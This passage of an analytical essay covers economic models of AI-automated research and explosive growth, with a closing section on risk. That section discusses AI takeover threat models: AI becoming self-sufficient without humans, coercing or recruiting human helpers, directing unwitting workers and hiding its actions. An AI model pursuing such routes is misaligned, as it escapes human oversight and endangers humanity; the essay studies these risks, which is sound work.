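Chip designers, software researchers and robotics engineers use one another's results, so a realistic model needs more than two equations. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. The network has two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, one sector's discoveries help another, whose discoveries help the first. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

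According to Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates exactly when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities is above one. The matrix covers every stock that builds up over time, such as software efficiency and several kinds of compute. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly addition to one stock rises when another stock is 1% larger. The eigenvalue extends the total elasticity of a single stock to the whole network. For the two-equation model, it is 0.9 when *q* is 0.4, exactly 1 when *q* is 0.6, and about 1.2 when *q* is 0.9.

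In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and that other sectors are 5% automated. With the feedback strength set to match recent trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite output at that point.

Even 5% automation elsewhere could matter if software research is already close to the threshold for acceleration. Suppose, as an invented example, that software research has an elasticity of 0.95 to its own results, just below the 1 it would need to accelerate alone, and that hardware research has one of 0.3. The shortfalls are 0.05 and 0.7, and their product is 0.035. A link of 0.2 in each direction gives a product of 0.04, which is larger, so the two accelerate together.

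Conversely, if software's elasticity were 0.8 instead of 0.95, the product of the shortfalls would be 0.14, and the two links would have to average almost 0.4. The six-year figure therefore depends heavily on how close software research is to sustaining itself, which is the number researchers disagree about most. The figure also takes complete automation of software research as its starting point and does not predict when or whether that will happen.

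Davidson and colleagues also considered bottlenecks, which are tasks that hold back the rest because AI can't yet do them. They found that growth was still explosive as long as AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This is a demanding condition, because the last tasks to automate are probably the hardest.

One simplification makes the forecast too cautious. Ord points out that the model treats AI progress as a fall in the compute needed to do one human researcher's work. It therefore includes growth in the number of human-level AI researchers, but not the possibility that developers could also make each one more intelligent.

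### How close software is to the threshold

Full automation of software research has not happened, so a separate question is how strong the software loop is now. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three numbers together and asks whether the result is above one:

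1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, so they set this number to 1.
2. The response of the index to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. A doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 points.
3. The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research productivity. There is almost no direct evidence for this number.

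Software progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

A rough comparison uses the 16 points of progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of this period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

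The 9% is probably too high. The engineers were estimating their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimated it. Technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. Researchers are also only one input to AI research. If their pay made up a third of the cost, a 9% gain in their productivity would raise total research effort by about 3%.

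The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a more recent estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement across all stages of training. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the reported 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

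The loop appears to be getting stronger. Improving today's models saves researchers hours of work, whereas improving GPT-1 did not help them. An average over the whole period therefore understates how much the latest improvement helped. Self-sustaining acceleration in software had probably not begun by mid-2026, but the evidence is too weak to show how far away it was.

### What the 15% threshold leaves out

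This calibration holds compute fixed to test whether better software alone would lead to ever faster progress, so it leaves out the physical loop.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a fuller condition for accelerating growth, which adds two routes through the economy. In the first, more capable AI raises output, which pays for the compute and data used in training. In the second, the extra output pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers. Growth accelerates if the contributions of the software loop and these two routes add up to more than one. At 9% a point, the software loop contributes about 0.6, so the two routes together have to contribute more than about 0.4.

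A rough calculation, which leaves out data and assumes that compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, shows that the two routes supply 0.4 if each point on the index raises output by about 4%. At that rate, world output would have almost doubled over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. It did not. The paper also cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

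AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which is more than 4% per point. The loop could therefore be strong enough for growth to accelerate within the AI industry alone, at least while the industry can take chips and money from the rest of the economy.

Even the fuller condition leaves out robots and factories. Output pays for compute and data, but machines never make more machines. In the two-equation model, adding automated factories would raise *q* directly, perhaps from below 0.5 to nearly one. The figures of 9% and 15% describe software in 2026, so they are poor evidence about an economy in which machines build the chip plants.

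### Limits on running research in parallel

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues against the assumption in most of these models that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team doing the same work only repeats the first team's discovery. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

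In Trammell's example, engineers are trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and start again. A very accurate simulator might let them run many of the tests at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the tools that let them work in parallel.

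AI research has the same difficulty. Training a model involves a long series of calculations, each depending on the one before. More chips allow more training runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating work and use one another's results. They might coordinate better than people do, since they can share code and records instantly. But copies of the same model currently tend to have the same blind spots.

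Growth after machines take over research depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

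Hardly anyone has measured this. The closest evidence comes from a METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run gained almost nothing. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The result comes from a single run on one task, and it doesn't show whether the agents lacked good ideas or coordinated poorly. Still, it is a reason not to assume that research increases in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

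In the two-equation model, a limit of this kind makes *a* fall as industry grows, because extra compute adds less and less to AI progress. If *a* fell to zero, growth would eventually fade even with *q* at 0.9. With *q* at one, industry could still speed up as long as capability kept improving, but much more gradually.

### The time taken to go round the loop

Ord raises a related objection to models in which output reaches infinity. The equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but a real feedback loop takes time to complete. Ord calls this time the generation time, and shows that output can't become infinite on a particular date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

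Suppose that each generation of AI takes a year to build the next. If the first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second three times and the third four times, capability grows faster than exponentially, but it is still finite after any number of years, so there is no singularity. If the first generation takes a year but each later one takes half as long as the last, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds two years. Infinitely many generations would then fit into that time, and even a fixed improvement in each one would make capability infinite.

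In the usual equations, any elasticity above one leads to a singularity, but Ord shows that slightly different equations allow growth to accelerate forever without one. For example, if capability *C* increases at the rate *C* · log *C*, its proportional growth rate rises without limit, but capability never becomes infinite in finite time.

AI systems might eventually produce a software update in days, but the physical loop includes the months that wafers spend in a fab and the years needed to build one. Faster machines could shorten these times, but not to zero. The combined growth of AI and industry could therefore accelerate through several doublings without reaching a singularity. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the generation time can't get any shorter. After that, the growth rate could rise only if each cycle brought a larger percentage improvement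 than the one before.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability literally to become infinite, and a model may still describe a large range of progress correctly before it fails. The simulation's singularity in year six is therefore best taken to mean that, if the assumptions about automation hold, progress becomes extremely fast before then and factors outside the equations start to determine its pace.

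## How tasks that resist automation slow growth

The models that project the fastest growth assume that machines do nearly everything, but people may still do some tasks for years after machines take over the rest. A necessary task that improves slowly and limits total output is called a weak link. For example, even if cranes, drawings and concrete were free, a builder couldn't open an office block until someone had wired it.

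How much a scarce task limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, production needs inputs in fixed proportions, like a recipe in which extra flour is useless without more eggs. Below one, the scarce task limits total output however abundant the others become. At one or above, enough of the abundant tasks can make up for any shortage of the scarce one.

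### The ceiling on output

Suppose that production consists of many equally important tasks, that people do all of them at first, and that one unit of work goes into each. If *e* is the elasticity of substitution, the standard formula for output is

*Y* = (average of *y*^(−*k*))^(−1/*k*), with *k* = (1 − *e*)/*e*

where *y* is the amount of work that goes into each task. Output starts at 1.

Now let machines do all but a share *h* of the tasks, in unlimited amounts and for nothing. For those tasks *y* is infinite, so *y*^(−*k*) is zero and they drop out of the average. All the workers move to the remaining tasks, where *y* rises to 1/*h*. The average becomes *h* × *h*^*k*, or *h*^(1+*k*), and output becomes *h*^(−(1+*k*)/*k*), which simplifies to

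*h*^(−1/(1 − *e*))

This is the ceiling as a multiple of the original output. If the workers stay where they were, the average is *h*, and the ceiling is only *h*^(−*e*/(1 − *e*)).

With an *e* of 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey in equal stages. If 19 of 20 stages take no time, the journey takes a twentieth as long. If everyone who worked on those 19 stages then helps with the last one, that stage also goes 20 times faster, making the whole journey 20 × 20, or 400, times faster.

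| Share of tasks that stay human | Ceiling if *e* = 0: workers move / stay | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 / 1 | 2.7 / 1.3 | 4 / 2 |
| 20% | 5 / 1 | 10 / 2 | 25 / 5 |
| 5% | 20 / 1 | 72 / 3.6 | 400 / 20 |
| 1% | 100 / 1 | 720 / 7.2 | 10,000 / 100 |

The ceiling limits how large output can get, but growth can be very fast on the way there. With people doing 5% of tasks and an *e* of 0.5, output reaches 83 times its original level when machines do 100 times as much work on their tasks as people once did, but only about 205 times when machines do 400 times as much.

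The table shows why economists argue about *e*. Studies mostly put the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between individual tasks should be lower, because those estimates also reflect companies handing whole tasks to machines. Data on computers also suggest a low elasticity. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have bought so much more of it that its share rose.

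### What automation has contributed so far

That evidence comes from the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), who use a task model like this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. In their account, a company automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving while people get better at any given task very slowly. They estimate that in American private business between 1950 and 2023, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

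They also calculate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and equipment) after 1950 would have disappeared if companies had kept improving their machines but never used them for any new task. Machines did only about a third of the tasks in 1950, so even if those tasks had become almost free, the other two-thirds would still have limited output.

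No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated them in each decade. Its answers imply that machines' share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with people losing about 1.7% of their remaining tasks each year. If the true pace was half that, the method can show only that machines had an advantage of 0.1 points a year, rather than 3.6, and most of the measured contribution of automation could disappear.

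Automation's estimated contribution to past economic growth also depends on how automation is defined. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a February talk, puts that contribution at around half. If only the moment when a task switches from labor to machines counts as automation, the contribution is zero.

### A forecast of slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti extend the model into the future. Research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more research. This is the same kind of loop as before, but with weak links. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas get harder to find and that people improve at each task by 0.5% a year.

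In the January 2026 version, which uses an *e* of 0.5, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output per person is only 4% higher by 2040 than if growth had stayed constant, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti warned that these numbers were likely to change. In the March version, which uses an *e* of 0.3, the gain by 2060 falls to 13%.

The change has a larger effect on the distant future. In January the total elasticity of the loop was 1.40, which is above one, so growth eventually explodes. But with output per person initially growing at 1.4% a year, the explosion takes about 1/(0.40 × 0.014), or 180 years. In March the total elasticity was 0.95, so growth instead approaches a steady rate of 19% a year, over an even longer period. The difference would not be noticeable within the lifetime of anyone alive today, but a modest revision to one uncertain number moved the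 model from endless acceleration to steady growth.

Growth data may not settle whether people will always have something essential to do. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task, one in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and one in which people always do 3% of tasks. If automation continues at roughly its past pace, growth looks almost the same in all three for 75 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, because someone still has to decide which calculation to do or which hypothesis to test.

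### How the pace of automation drives the result

The ceiling formula shows why the forecast growth is so slow. If people lose a fraction *x* of their remaining tasks each year, *h* shrinks at the rate *x* and the ceiling rises at the rate *x*/(1 − *e*). In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, output per person eventually grows at about this rate plus the 0.5% a year by which people improve.

The next table applies the formula to other speeds, starting from the 19% of tasks that people still did in 2023.

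| Share of remaining tasks that people lose each year | Years until people do only 5% of tasks | Yearly rise in the ceiling, *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (past average) | 79 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4.2% (past average for computer makers) | 32 | 6% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 13 | 14% | 20% |
| 20% | 7 | 29% | 40% |

Within the range of elasticities that the evidence supports, the pace of automation matters much more than *e*. In the model, automation speeds up as ideas accumulate, but it starts at its historical average pace, and the feedback loop takes decades to raise that pace much. A small boost to research has a large effect. In the January version, a single 25% improvement in research productivity raises the gain in 2040 from 4% to 22%.

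Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines at once, whereas in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. If only electricians still had scarce skills, their wages would rise sharply and robot companies would work on wiring. The model also can't represent AI that specifically improves AI, and it takes its parameters from decades when computers couldn't write a program or hold a conversation.

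These are good reasons to doubt the 4%, but Coey doesn't calculate a replacement and admits that suggesting improvements to a model is much easier than building one. Some suggestions would also change less than they seem to. For example, Coey proposes adding "digital workers" that companies can produce in any number, but the model already lets machines replace workers completely at a task, so digital workers would mainly mean faster automation of more tasks.

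The March version, which appeared after Coey's essay, partly addresses the problem of old data by simulating an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In this simulation, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must still do some essential tasks. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it does not describe the current economy.

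The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, predicting that robots will match typical human workers at general physical labour around 2030 (*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, 2026). By the formula above, people would have to lose nearly a fifth of their remaining tasks every year for the economy to grow that fast. Bayesian Investor bases the forecast on the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and claims that the trend will carry over to physical work. That step is doubtful, because robots still have a lot of trouble with touch and reliability. But the underlying point is sound: once the remaining weak links are energy or minerals instead of human labour, *e* no longer measures how far people hold the economy back.

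### Whether freed workers can do the remaining tasks

Binder accepts that machines may not be able to do everything, but argues that people freed from other jobs can do the rest. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Binder adds that by then someone will probably have automated that task too.

The figure of 20 matches the ceiling for an *e* of zero, so it rests on a conservative assumption about substitution. Twentyfold growth is about 4.3 doublings. On Binder's timetable, the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two, and each later one takes a little over a year, so growth would reach the limit after about nine years.

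The reply's assumption about workers is much less cautious. If nobody moves into the remaining 5% of tasks, the ceiling is 1 when *e* is zero, which means no growth. If enough people retrain to triple the workforce in those tasks, the ceiling is 3 when *e* is zero, 11 when it is 0.3 and 60 when it is 0.5.

Some retraining would be hard. A commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that an airline pilot can't become a paediatrician in a day, and that changing careers gets harder with age. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, but once the economy doubles every year, the number of electricians would have to do the same. AI guidance could shorten the training, and redesigned buildings could need less wiring, but some skills would still take years to learn.

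The size of the workforce supports Binder's view, though. Only about one American worker in seven is in construction, manufacturing, mining or utilities. Even if a fifth of the work in those industries still needed people, a much less favourable assumption than one task in 20, their current workers could support fivefold growth. At today's output, the remaining human tasks would occupy less than 3% of the national workforce, so the industries could grow about 35-fold if every worker in the country could do them, and almost 18-fold if half could. A shortage of suitable skills in the right places would probably still slow growth in the first few years, before training caught up.

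### Where the last human tasks are

The comparison also shows that which tasks still need people matters more than how many do. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people might keep doing for decades: caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. To build machines and steel mills, an economy needs the wiring and perhaps the negotiation, but not the other three.

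*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, argues more generally that a group of industries that supply one another can grow while others lag, as long as the group needs little from outside. The post's example is a core of automated mines and factories that makes its own machines and buys a few difficult items, such as chips. The post disputes a common claim that automating a share *X* of the economy can raise output at most 1/(1 − *X*) times, or 20 times for 95%. According to the post, this limit assumes that every industry has to grow in proportion, but a tenfold rise in steel production doesn't require ten times as many lawsuits.

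One commenter objected that a self-contained core would need most of a large country's industries, because nearly everything in a modern economy depends on nearly everything else. Almost any product, for example, is within three steps of steel, concrete and copper wire. The post's author, who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, agrees that the core would be very big but thinks it could leave out most of today's manufacturing, which serves consumers.

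Binder's calculation with the input-output tables supports both of them. The fastest-growing mix of industries does not include hospitals or schools. But nearly two-fifths of the mix's output comes from industries other than construction, metals and machine-building, and a task that only people can do in any of those industries could hold back the whole mix.

The core could still buy a lot from slow industries. If it used 1% of a country's legal work at first, it could grow 100-fold before it needed every lawyer, and it could outbid other clients long before then. Chips would be harder to buy, because the core would need more of them with every new robot, and outside suppliers couldn't double their fab capacity every year unless they were automated too.

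Hard tasks inside the core don't always need a robot that can do them. Another commenter mentioned that Tesla struggled to get robots to handle flexible sheets such as insulation. The author suggests redesigning the product. Refrigerator makers produce foam directly inside the cavity, so nobody has to handle a sheet, and electric car makers can replace some flexible wires with rigid metal parts. Removing a task this way lowers *h* just as automating it would, though redesign helps least with repairs and construction.

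### Mental work without physical work

AI may be able to do nearly all office work some years before robots can do most physical work. Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which AI supplies unlimited amounts of half of all human work, which accounts for a third of GDP. GDP then rises by just under 20% if *e* is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5.

The calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If all of them moved into the remaining jobs and the stock of equipment stayed the same, GDP would rise by about 48% in the first case and 100% in the second. Either way, the gain from unlimited thinking is limited because output still depends on builders, drivers and machines.

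Some estimates are far higher. In a 2025 Epoch AI article, Matthew Barnett used a language model to classify tasks and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. He then estimated how easily remote work can replace in-person work, using data that include the pandemic, when about a third of the American workforce moved online and output held up well. The estimated elasticity of substitution was about 12. With this value rounded to 10, a thousandfold increase in remote labour raises output 300-fold, but with a pessimistic value of 0.5, output rises only 1.5- to 3-fold.

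The pandemic is poor evidence for the high value. When an accountant starts working from home, remote work rises, in-person work falls and output hardly changes. This looks like easy substitution in the data, but the accountant is still doing the same job, so it doesn't show that more accounting can replace bricklaying. The jobs that moved online were also the easiest to move, and government spending helped keep output up.

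A published critique of Barnett's article adds that an elasticity measured over small changes may not hold over a thousandfold change. It describes an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each of which needs both remote and in-person work. At first, customers can easily switch between the firms, so the overall elasticity is about 10. As remote labour becomes nearly free, the in-person work that each firm still needs makes up a growing share of costs, and the overall elasticity drops below one. In one version, output stalls at about 2.3 times its starting level. The example shows only that this can happen, but it makes the 300-fold figure very hard to defend.

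The low estimates have a different problem, which is that they are based on an increase in mental work but no change in which physical tasks machines can do. Abundant engineering could produce better robots that can do more physical tasks. Output would then rise modestly from the extra mental work alone, and later by much more if the robots worked.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same ceiling formula to AI research, with an *e* of 0.61. If people still did 5% of the research tasks, AI could raise research output by a factor of about 2,200 at most. Reaching that ceiling would also take enough computing power. If AI can do more research tasks but each one takes as much computing as before, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more work. In the paper's model, research therefore accelerates only if progress is fast enough in both the range of tasks AI can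 do and how efficiently it does them. Efficiency is the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The tasks that people still do may therefore limit AI research less than the amount of work AI gets out of each chip.

### Cost disease, and GDP against physical output

The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay rises anyway, because otherwise they would leave for industries where productivity has grown. Services like this therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, which is known as cost disease. An industrial explosion would make it far worse. If robots made cars almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever still needed a person, such as childcare or live music.

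Cost disease is also why GDP can grow slowly while physical output grows very fast. Suppose people spend 30% of their money on manufactured goods and 70% on human services, *e* between the two is 0.5, and the amount of services stays fixed.

| Physical output of goods | Goods' share of spending | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 |
| 2 times | 18% | 1.18 times |
| 10 times | 4% | 1.37 times |
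| 1,000 times | 0.04% | 1.43 times |

Ten doublings of manufacturing output raise GDP by less than half. Consumers' tastes limit GDP here, just as production requirements limit output. Binder doesn't convert physical output into GDP, because automation would transform the prices needed for the conversion. Physical output can matter even when it adds little to GDP. A country's military strength, for example, depends on how many drones it can build, even if each one costs almost nothing.

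The example assumes that consumers buy all the goods. In an economy that uses machines to build more machines, owners buy a large share of the machines themselves, and they pay high prices because the return is so high. If half of all spending went on machines and machine output grew by 60% a year, GDP would grow by about 30% a year even if no other output grew. The gap between physical output and GDP would therefore appear mainly once investment slowed and people had most of the goods they wanted. The early years of an industrial explosion should be easy to see in GDP.

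### Acemoglu's forecast

The best-known low forecast comes from the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu. As Jones and Tonetti report, he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will take over, roughly 5%, by the average saving on that work, roughly 14%, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

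Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and arrived at 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much. Binder complains that a Nobel laureate's forecast of about 1% of GDP over ten years, apparently the same work, in effect holds AI at its 2023 level. The criticism is fair insofar as the 5% depends on what AI could do then, because it can do a good deal more now. But the forecast covers the whole economy over ten years, and most companies still see no effect on their productivity, so it may prove too low for the 2020s but not wildly wrong.

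These forecasts measure different things under different assumptions.

| Source | Quantity | What machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity over ten years | About 5% of work | Under 0.1 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, January version | Output per person compared with its trend | More tasks each year, starting at about the past pace | 4% higher by 2040, 19% by 2060 |
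| Jones and Tonetti, computer version | Growth in output per person | More tasks each year, at the pace of the computer industry | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Economic growth | Most human labour, from about 2030 | At least 30% a year by 2040 |
| Binder | Physical output | Everything in the industries that make machines | Doubles roughly every year |

Acemoglu's figure and Binder's could both be right, since Acemoglu's describes the next few years with limited AI and Binder's describes an economy after full automation. Jones and Tonetti expect the transition to full automation to take longer than the faster forecasts do. The most useful evidence would be a reliable yearly count of the tasks that machines take over from people, but the best series so far is ChatGPT's estimate for each decade.

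## How the feedback could raise risk

People who worry about this feedback fear that governments might have too little time to respond, that AI systems might stop needing people, that one country might overpower the rest, or that rulers might stop needing their own citizens. Each danger depends on a different part of the loop, and only some require growth to accelerate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real influence over the future. Typically, something goes wrong, the harm spreads, and people fail both to stop it and to recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others. Automated industry mainly affects the later steps. It could make an AI system or a government with a harmful goal much harder to stop, but it wouldn't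 give an AI system that goal.

### Less time to respond

Laws, elections and official statistics run on calendar schedules, however fast the economy grows. In 2026, for example, the newest of the US input-output tables published every five years still described 2017. If the economy had doubled every year since, it would have been 512 times as large as the tables showed.

| Doubling time of physical output | Growth while a new law takes three years | Growth in a four-year presidential term | Growth in the five years between surveys |
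|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.09-fold | 1.13-fold | 1.16-fold |
| 2 years | 2.8-fold | 4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 256-fold | 1,024-fold |

Technology might also change faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the developments of the last century happen in ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a different and much riskier decision.

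The example is a little misleading for industrial growth, which wouldn't by itself shorten a confrontation between two governments. The need for laws also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of machines. New kinds of weapons or machines strain institutions more than larger numbers of familiar ones do. But some problems do grow with quantity, such as pollution, demand for land and the number of armed drones. If industry ran on fossil fuels and doubled every year, its emissions would rise eightfold during a three-year delay in limiting them.

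Physical growth could also help governments keep up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* compares viruses, which spread by themselves, with vaccines, which people have to manufacture, distribute and give to each patient. AI could speed up the design of both, but defenders would then fall behind because their remaining work is physical. Automated factories would speed up some of that work. Threats like this are probably most dangerous while AI software is far ahead of industry.

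### When AI systems stop needing people

AI systems today depend on people who mine copper, repair transformers and run chip fabs. If those people died or stopped work, the power would fail and nobody would replace worn-out chips. Full automation of physical production would end this dependence.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a test for AI self-sufficiency in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and print chips, and later find substitutes for materials that ran short. The robots to do this would already have to be in place, so AI that could run a power station but had never been given control of one might fail. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible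 within five years and more likely than not within ten.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks it will take far longer for AI to stop needing humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gives a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

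Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is control, which better AI would solve. Lee thinks robot hands are still much worse than human ones, and that repairs will be a serious obstacle, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not good value. Lee also points to Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

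Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, Lee says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems to do that work, because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

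The evidence from factories favours Lee, since few of the humanoid robots sold in 2026 are used to make goods. A self-sufficient industry within five years looks very unlikely if AI systems have to rely on robots roughly like today's. Building one within ten years would require rapid progress in robotics and rapid construction, though it could be much smaller than today's economy. Cotra's forecast also includes the possibility that AI systems invent tiny machines that copy themselves, and nobody has a good way to estimate the odds of that.

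How many people AI systems still need may matter more than when they will stop needing any. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the AI population. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI system trying to take over might be able to coerce or recruit enough helpers. Lee doubts that it will fall so far before full automation, because the awkward remaining tasks are scattered around the world and need people on site, such as at a mine in Chile.

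Suppose the industry needs 30 million people today. Automating 99% of their work would reduce that to 300,000, and automating 99.99% would reduce it to 3,000. But if the industry grew tenfold at the same time, it would need ten times as many. In an industry that doubles every year, the number of people falls only if the human work needed per unit of output drops by more than half each year. Fast growth could therefore prolong the dependence on human workers, unless AI systems were willing to manage with a much smaller industry.

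AI's dependence on human workers is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Dictators have always depended on people who greatly outnumbered them, and many stayed in power for decades. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over while people still did key physical jobs. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before it can run factories with robots, so there may be a long period when people do the physical work and AI makes most of the decisions. Those workers could still refuse, but they might not know what their work was for.

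The RAND researcher Michael Vermeer, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lists four things that AI would need in order to cause human extinction:

- the goal of doing so
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

Automated industry would supply the last of these and make the second easier to get. Vermeer's team concluded that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To kill the survivors, AI would need machines that kept working after society had collapsed.

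Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system would not need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. The system could keep people working until robots replaced them, though until then a general refusal to work could still shut it down. The need for human labour therefore protects people much better against extinction than against losing control.

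### What a two-year lead is worth

Armies need factories as well as soldiers, and automation would make factories matter more. Binder argues that a country with few people but a large automated industry could have far more firepower than a much more populous country without one. If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival.

If both countries then grow at the same steady rate, the advantage stays fourfold. In general, a country with a lead of *L* years produces 2^(*L*/*D*) times as much as the other, where *D* is the doubling time. A two-year lead means about 6% more output at today's growth rates, four times as much if output doubles every year, and 16 times as much if it doubles every six months.

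Even the fourfold advantage would take years to appear, by the earlier formula for the first doubling. The next table compares two countries of equal size that each invest 13% of their original output in an automated sector that can grow at 0.6 a year. One country starts two years before the other.

| Years since the leader began | Leader's total output | Follower's total output | Leader's advantage |
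|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.2-fold |
| 4 | 1.72 | 1.17 | 1.5-fold |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.1-fold |
| 8 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 2.7-fold |
| 10 | 30 | 9.7 | 3.1-fold |

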